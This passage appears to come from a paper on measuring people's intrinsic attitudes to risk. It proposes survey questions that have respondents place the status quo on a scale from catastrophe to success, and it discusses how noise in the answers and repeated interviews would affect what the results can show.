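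To isolate intrinsic risk attitude, surveys need a question that involves no gamble. Respondents could place the status quo on a scale from catastrophe to success, judging only how much better each outcome is than the one below it. Someone who places it 72% of the way up would, if neutral to risk in welfare, accept up to about a 28% chance of catastrophe for a chance at success. If they accept only 13%, they may dislike risk in welfare or give too much weight to small probabilities of disaster. Asking about gambles over the same outcomes at several probabilities could help to distinguish these explanations.

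Experiments with money and health suggest that the answers would be noisy, so researchers would need to ask each question in more than one way and ask the same people again later. They would also need to check whether people can judge extinction on such a scale. If a respondent placed the status quo 72% of the way up the scale in one interview and 87% in the next, the skeptic's tolerance of 13% would no longer be evidence of a dislike of risk in welfare.
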